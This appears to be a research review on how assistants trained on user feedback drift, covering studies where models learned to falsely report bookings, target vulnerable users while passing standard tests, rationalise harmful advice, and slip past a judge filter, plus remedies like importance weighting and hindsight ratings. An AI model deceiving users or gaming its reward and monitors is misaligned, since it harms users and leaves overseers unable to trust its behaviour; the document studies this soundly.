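The original model showed almost no problematic behaviour, except that it agreed with users' politics quite often and gave some poor advice on risky steps. Within a few rounds of training, harmful behaviour had appeared in every setting, and it became more extreme as training continued. The booking model misled users about its actions, and the advice model changed how users later behaved. Harmful behaviour also appeared after training Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

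At first, every simulated user rewarded these answers, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk, so the researchers repeated that setting with a mix of users. Those whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement. The rest were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise everyone else appropriately. It did so even without being told outright that these users were gullible.

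Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so training favoured using whatever clues separated the two groups. This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. If a model gives harmful answers to all of the vulnerable 2% and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful answers rises by only two percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

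Reading a model's reasoning might not reveal the problem either. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They hadn't trained it on any written reasoning.

One countermeasure, adding examples from safety datasets, didn't help much with therapy-style talk, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

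The other countermeasure used GPT-4o-mini to judge conversations and keep harmful ones from being used as good examples. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather. This problem was harder for the judge to detect.

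### Would real users reward this?

The simulated users' instructions made them likely to approve of harmful answers, so the experiments show how such feedback affects training, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority would be enough, and that there is reason to expect one because people like validation, often click before any harm has appeared, and can't see everything an assistant does. Testing the same settings on real people would be expensive and ethically difficult.

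This reply is most convincing for the booking setting, where nobody in the conversation can see that the booking failed, so any user might reward a false confirmation. It is least convincing for advice on risky steps, where the simulated users generally enjoyed the harmful choice and the researchers call that setup unrealistic.

The 2% result also depends on a clear signal. Real clicks are rare and noisy, and commercial developers combine them with other rewards, so training might not pick up what such a small group likes. But months of conversation reveal much more about a real user than a short prompt does.

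Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, and RLHF still produced answers that misled them. But these evaluators judged as outsiders, and the model had no information about them as individuals.

Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, provide partial evidence from actual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate claims of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

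Severe cases were uncommon. The most frequent kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships.

To see how users felt about conversations like these, Sharma and colleagues classified a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

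When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more positive ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users appeared to have acted against their values, often because they regretted it. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and later said it "wasn't me". Users usually have to notice that something went wrong before they give a bad rating, and those who have adopted a false belief haven't noticed.

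This suggests that harmful influence can earn approval from real people, but it doesn't show that the influence caused the approval. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the automated classifier made mistakes.

Moderate or severe risk also became more common among the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain all of the increase. But as assistants make fewer basic mistakes, people may submit fewer ratings about failed tasks, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

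Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would reproduce users' apparent preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the unselected ones, so this reward model neither noticeably favoured such answers, as raw clicks might have, nor discouraged them.

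Cheng and colleagues' controlled experiments provide better evidence that the same answers can both please people and change them. The sycophantic answers earned higher ratings, but they also made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the conflict, as the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* notes. A developer that trained on those ratings would be rewarding answers that had just changed what the raters intended to do.

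### Whose preferences count

When an assistant has misled someone, the natural judgement to rely on is the one the person makes after learning the truth. The traveller at the airport would take back the thumbs-up, and few people would say that the earlier click was the better guide. Choosing between earlier and later judgements is harder when the person knows the facts and simply wants something different from before.

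*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or defeat the purpose of her first instruction.

The problem is worse if the assistant caused the user to change. Suppose an assistant trained for user satisfaction learns that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content. She now endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it before.

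Carroll and colleagues compare possible answers by writing a separate reward function for each state a person might be in. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which his original preferences value at −100 points. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories becomes worthwhile from the third step onwards. If it uses only his original preferences, it should never show him any.

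They examine eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for it | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores everyone they were before, so almost any influence can pay |
| The person at the start | Later changes can't earn extra reward | Can lock in early mistakes, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
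| The person as they would have become without the AI | Allows natural change | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, but with a ban on altering how they change | Rules out influence | May leave the AI with almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Removes any reward for long-term influence | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
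| One version chosen as correct | Gives a single clear standard | Someone must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every version the person could become | Nobody ends up worse off than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

Optimizing for a user's initial preferences gives the system no incentive to win over the user's later self, but it can lock in the views the user started with. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them and pull him back if he changes his mind. Retraining wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob would express the same preference each time.

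The rule can also push people away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

Developers who train on users' reactions choose, intentionally or not, a rule for which of a person's changing preferences count. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement come closest to using the preferences a person has at each moment. They compare standard RLHF to using the preferences a person has at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

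The researchers themselves proposed the rule that protects every version of a person. It permits influence if every version prefers the outcome to having no AI at all. Among the options that meet this condition, it excludes any option if another would be better for one version and no worse for the rest. The rule could allow a tutor that teaches skills a pupil will value in any case. In Bob's example, the two versions disagree so sharply that the system may do nothing. The researchers suggest that a developer in that position consider whether to build the system at all.

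Suppose the system plays Bob classical music that he dislikes at first and later loves, with the same −100 and +100 points as in the conspiracy example. Many people would say the system had broadened his taste, though the mathematics is identical. To treat the two cases differently, a developer has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, because users' ratings don't contain that judgement, whether they are given before or after the influence.

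## Ways to correct for the loop

Changed preferences are hard to correct for, but developers can repair simpler faults in the data. Some remedies address one type of loop, such as foresighted policy optimization for reward models, reference data for repeated selection, or launch rules and safety filters for harmful updates. Others apply to almost any assistant that learns from its own use, and change which answers users see, who judges them and when, or what developers record.

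### Showing answers at random

Suppose people ask an assistant for feedback on their work. It picks its manner at random, giving an agreeable answer 95% of the time and a candid one 5% of the time. After 1,000 answers, the log looks like this:

| Answer | Times shown | Liked | Likes per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 950 | 570 (60%) | 600 |
| Candid | 50 | 35 (70%) | 700 |

Users like candid answers more often than agreeable ones. But agreeable answers are shown far more often, so they make up 570 of the 605 liked answers, or 94%. If the developer trains the next model to imitate the liked answers, it will hardly be more candid than this one. Dividing each number of likes by that kind of answer's chance of being shown (570 by 0.95 and 35 by 0.05) gives the last column and reverses the ranking. With these weights, candid answers make up 54% of the training set instead of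 6%.

*Importance weighting* extends this idea to policies that nobody has tried yet:

estimated approval = average of (rating × new probability of the answer / old probability)

For a policy that gives each kind of answer half the time, each like on an agreeable answer counts as 0.53 and each like on a candid answer counts as 10. The weighted likes add up to 650 per 1,000 answers, so the developer can expect 65% approval without trying the new policy on any users.

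The estimate is imprecise because it relies heavily on only 50 candid answers. The 70% figure has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the ten-point lead could easily be luck. Another 1,000 answers with the same results would make the lead about twice its standard error. Showing candid answers more often would reveal sooner whether the lead is real, but more users would get the worse answer if candour turned out to be unpopular or unhelpful.

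The random choice matters as much as the weights. Without it, the assistant might be candid mainly with people who ask for criticism, and the 70% would partly reflect who those people are. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which set out much of this method for live systems, gives an example from kidney stone treatment. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall because doctors mostly used it on small stones, which are easier to treat.

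Bottou and colleagues tested importance weighting on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An advertisement had to reach a certain score to appear above the search results, and they multiplied this threshold by a random number for each page. From 22 million pages over five weeks, they estimated what would have happened with other thresholds. Their predictions closely matched the results on a separate set of pages with thresholds about 18% lower. Compared with pages they left alone, randomizing slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but didn't significantly change clicks or revenue.

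They also discarded the records with the largest weights, because a few of these can dominate the estimate. Discarding them makes the estimate too low, but by an amount they could bound. If the bound is wide, the developer needs to randomize more broadly. If sampling error is the larger problem, the developer can collect more of the same data.

Weighting cannot correct for an answer that had no chance of appearing. In a simulation of search rankings in *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), weighting failed when every document always appeared at the same rank and began to work once the ranking varied.

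### Applying the weights to an assistant

Language models already choose their words at random, but developers can't easily use this randomization to correct for the loop. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) explains that when there are very many options, as there are with possible answers, each has a tiny probability and the weights become unstable. For example, a 200-token answer gets a weight of about 52 if a new policy makes each token 2% more probable, and about 0.02 if it makes each token 2% less probable.

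Developers can avoid this by randomizing a simpler choice, such as the answer's style. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as the decision and uses similarities between the resulting sentences to learn more from each rating. The nearest case in a live assistant is *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which analyses logs from the pilot of an AI health coach. It treats each reply as a choice of tool and style, estimates the probability of each choice from the logs, and corrects for how likely a user was to leave a rating. But it evaluates one turn at a time and makes no claim about the long-term value of a policy.

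The correction for missing ratings deals with a separate bias. A user may copy a good factual answer into a document, but rarely copies a good reply in a casual chat. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, therefore estimate two probabilities for each answer: p, that the user likes it, and t, that a user who likes it will copy it. If the user didn't copy the answer, the chance that they liked it anyway is

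p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose users like 70% of both factual answers and chat replies, and never copy an answer they dislike. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, then they liked 32% of the factual answers they didn't copy. If they copy only 10% of the chat replies they like, then they liked 68% of the chat replies they didn't copy. Counting every uncopied answer as a dislike would therefore unfairly penalize chat replies.

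Wang and colleagues prove that their method removes the bias if it estimates these probabilities correctly. That is hard to do because the copy rate alone gives only the product of p and t. If 7% of users copy an answer, it could be that 70% like it and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 70% of those copy it. Their experiments simulated missing feedback by hiding ratings in existing datasets, so they don't show how well the method separates p from t with real users. A developer could get better evidence by asking a random sample of users for a rating.

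### What the weights leave unrepaired

Importance weighting corrects how much each rating counts, but not the rating itself. If 150 of the 600 likes per 1,000 agreeable answers come from users who believe a false claim in the answer, the weighted figure is still 600. The thumbs-up for the flight that was never booked is also wrong at any weight.

Weighting also can't show how users would have responded if the assistant had treated them differently for months. Bottou and colleagues explicitly excluded such reactions from their estimates. They randomized each page separately, regardless of who was viewing it, so that nobody would experience a consistently different Bing. They recommend tracking other measures alongside revenue, such as human judges' ratings of relevance, because a search engine can raise its revenue in ways that are worse for its users.

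In the warmth example, users' average taste and the assistant's warmth are both 1.33 at the stable point. If the developer varies the warmth of single answers, users will most often approve of answers near 1.33, which seems to confirm that the assistant's current warmth is right. But the test doesn't measure the tastes users would have developed with a cooler assistant. To measure those, the developer would have to give different groups of users assistants that differ in warmth, for long enough to change their tastes.

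### Reweighting the reward model's data

Importance weighting can also update a reward model that has learned from an older policy's answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without collecting any new answers or judgements. They train the policy for a while, then retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, giving each one the weight

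(new probability of answer A × new probability of answer B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

Comparisons now count for more when they are between answers the current policy might give. Training then continues from the current policy, which also becomes the new reference for the KL penalty.

The experiments used a gold reward model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues did. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, standard RLHF produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Using two reward models in succession raised this to 71.4%, and three raised it to 73.6%. The method also helped larger models, including one with 6.9 billion parameters, whose win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%.

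Reweighting may have had little to do with this. In a separate comparison with one training run per version, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
| Standard RLHF with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained with two reward models. The version with three reward models moved the reference again, so its extra gain could have the same cause. The weights for whole answers vary widely, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. As a result, the retraining weighted every comparison almost equally.

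Moving the reference also has a drawback, since in Chen and colleagues' analysis it lets small preferences dominate in the long run. Buying new comparisons, as in Wolf and colleagues' loop, costs more but covers answers that the old policy almost never gave.

### Judging answers after their consequences

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. Someone who has just received shopping advice rates it by how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether revealing the outcome before asking for the rating helps.

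In their main setting, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the details of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's *utility* is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. If the customer buys a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid.

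Researchers trained chatbots on the preferences of a simulated customer, played by a 70-billion-parameter language model. When the customer rated each conversation right after it ended, satisfaction rose during training but utility fell. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With *hindsight* ratings, the customer first learned whether the product met the requirement, then judged the conversation. A chatbot trained on these ratings truthfully reported that no option had 8K.

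Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in these two ways, with each person using only one of them. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and could return it:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
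| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of these chatbots were almost the same, so a developer who relied on those ratings might have released the worse one. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update after it passed a similar test with users.

Simulated outcomes let a developer train a chatbot without waiting for real outcomes or causing anyone to make a bad purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. An inaccurate simulation can still teach the chatbot the wrong behavior, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because its claims don't change the simulated product.

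Shopping for a required feature is a favourable case for hindsight ratings, because the outcome is clear and the customer's wishes stay fixed. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so that rating would not have penalized a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Hindsight ratings might also have failed to penalize Williams and colleagues' booking model for discouraging travel. Hindsight also doesn't help when the assistant has changed what someone wants, as with the user who came to share its politics.

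Code editors can use a simple form of delayed judgement by checking whether users keep the code they accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally trained its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximize acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. Its new model delivers 20% more of these, with a 12% higher acceptance rate, but GitHub also changed much else about the model's training. An early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its suggestions with unnecessary comments until GitHub penalized such comments. Cursor also measures whether Composer's edits stay in the code.

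Waiting to see an answer's consequences before rating it makes the data older. If a developer releases a model every day and waits 30 days to judge each answer, the judgements apply to a model 30 versions old. The developer must choose between fresh ratings that misleading answers can easily distort and better ratings that are out of date.

### Holding some users back

An ordinary A/B test compares two versions for a few days or weeks, usually among people who have already used many earlier versions. It can miss changes that build up gradually. To measure those, a developer can withhold updates from a random group of users for months.

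Recommender systems show why the groups need careful separation. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a large short-video platform where one group's recommendations included some slots reserved for new or little-seen videos. Ordinary tests often make such exploration look useless or harmful, because users immediately see videos that are less certain to suit them, while the benefits take months to appear. If both groups draw on the same videos, anything discovered through one group can also be recommended to the other, which hides the difference between them.

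Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, giving 5% of users 5% of the videos, for example. Over three months, exploration raised the number of videos with more than 10,000 positive reactions by 48%, counting only reactions after a video had stopped receiving extra exposure. *Online Matching* (2023) reports that exploring fresh videos on a live platform reduced overall engagement by only 0.05%. Exploration can be riskier for an assistant, though, because bad advice can do lasting harm, while a viewer can skip a bad video in a second.

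With assistants, the main thing the groups share is training data. If a developer trains one model on everyone's reactions and gives it to both groups, the comparison fails. Leaving one group with an old model isn't ideal either, because that model will also be less capable. It would be better to give the held-back group a model with the same improvements but no training on user reactions, though the developer would then have to train and maintain a second model. The developer should also count the people who leave each group.

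After some months, both groups could rate the same answers. If people who had used the updated assistant liked flattering answers more than the held-back group did, this would be good evidence that the assistant had changed their taste.

A large company can easily find enough people. If about 60% of users approve of an answer, it needs roughly 38,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point. The greater difficulties are that the experiment takes time, requires a second model and withholds improvements from some users. Security and safety fixes would still have to reach everyone. No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on an AI assistant.

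### Tests and raters outside the loop

Some faults please users or escape their notice, so developers also need judgements that don't come from users' reactions. GitHub runs Copilot's suggestions against software tests, has a separate language model score them, and asks experts in particular programming languages to try them. It compares versions of Copilot among users only after these checks. Each check can catch faults the others miss, since code can pass its tests and still be something programmers wouldn't want.

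These checks stay independent only while they don't influence the model. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good candidates, and each score has a random error of about one point. The best score will be almost two points too high on average. If the developer always releases the top scorer, later models may also come to suit the test's peculiarities, even though no one trains on it. A separate test that isn't used to choose the model would expose this, but the developer has to replace it once its results start to affect decisions.

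Independent raters are also hard to find now that more than a billion people use assistants. People who use ChatGPT daily may have picked up its style and opinions, and those who have never used it may not represent its users. Developers can at least record which assistants their raters use and check whether heavy users rate responses differently from other raters.

### Recording where training items came from

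Several of these corrections need information that developers must save when the model answers. A useful record would include the model's version, the full prompt, the probability of the answer, and who or what selected the answer for training. Ackermann and colleagues' method works only if the developer knows these probabilities for every answer in the reward model's data, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The health coach's researchers had to estimate these probabilities.

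Storing the probabilities for a million answers of 300 tokens takes only about 1.2 gigabytes, at four bytes per token. If they weren't stored, recovering them later requires the old model's weights and its exact settings.

Such records could also help remove an inherited habit. If they included the system prompt, a developer in OpenAI's position could find every answer generated with the Nerdy personality, including any that a search for creature words would miss. Removing all these answers would also discard many good examples. The records would cover only the developer's own data, so it couldn't use them to identify text that another company's assistant wrote or that users copied onto the web.

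### Which faults each measure reaches

Coding assistants routinely use delayed judgement and outside tests, so these are the best established of the measures. But neither GitHub nor Cursor has published a comparison that isolates their effect, and there is even less evidence from deployed assistants for the other measures.

| Measure | Faults it reaches | Faults it misses | Evidence from deployed assistants |
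|---|---|---|---|
| Random display with weighting | Too little data on rare answers; ratings that reflect who saw which answer | False beliefs behind ratings; changes in users | Estimates from a health-coach pilot, but no demonstrated improvement (the predictions for Bing's advertisements were accurate) |
| Off-policy reward correction | Reward models trained on an older policy's answers | Raters' mistakes; answers the old policy almost never gave | None |
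| Delayed judgement | Approval based on false promises or hidden failures | Lasting changes in taste; harm that appears after the judgement | Copilot and Cursor measure what users keep, but the effect is not isolated |
| Held-back groups | Gradual changes in users; loss of dissatisfied users | Detects these changes but doesn't reverse them | None (used in a video recommender) |
| Outside tests and raters | Faults that users like or don't notice | Faults that nobody tests for; raters' own exposure to assistants | Copilot uses several, but the effect is not isolated |
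| Provenance records | Habits inherited from earlier models; missing probabilities for weighting | AI text from outside the company | None |
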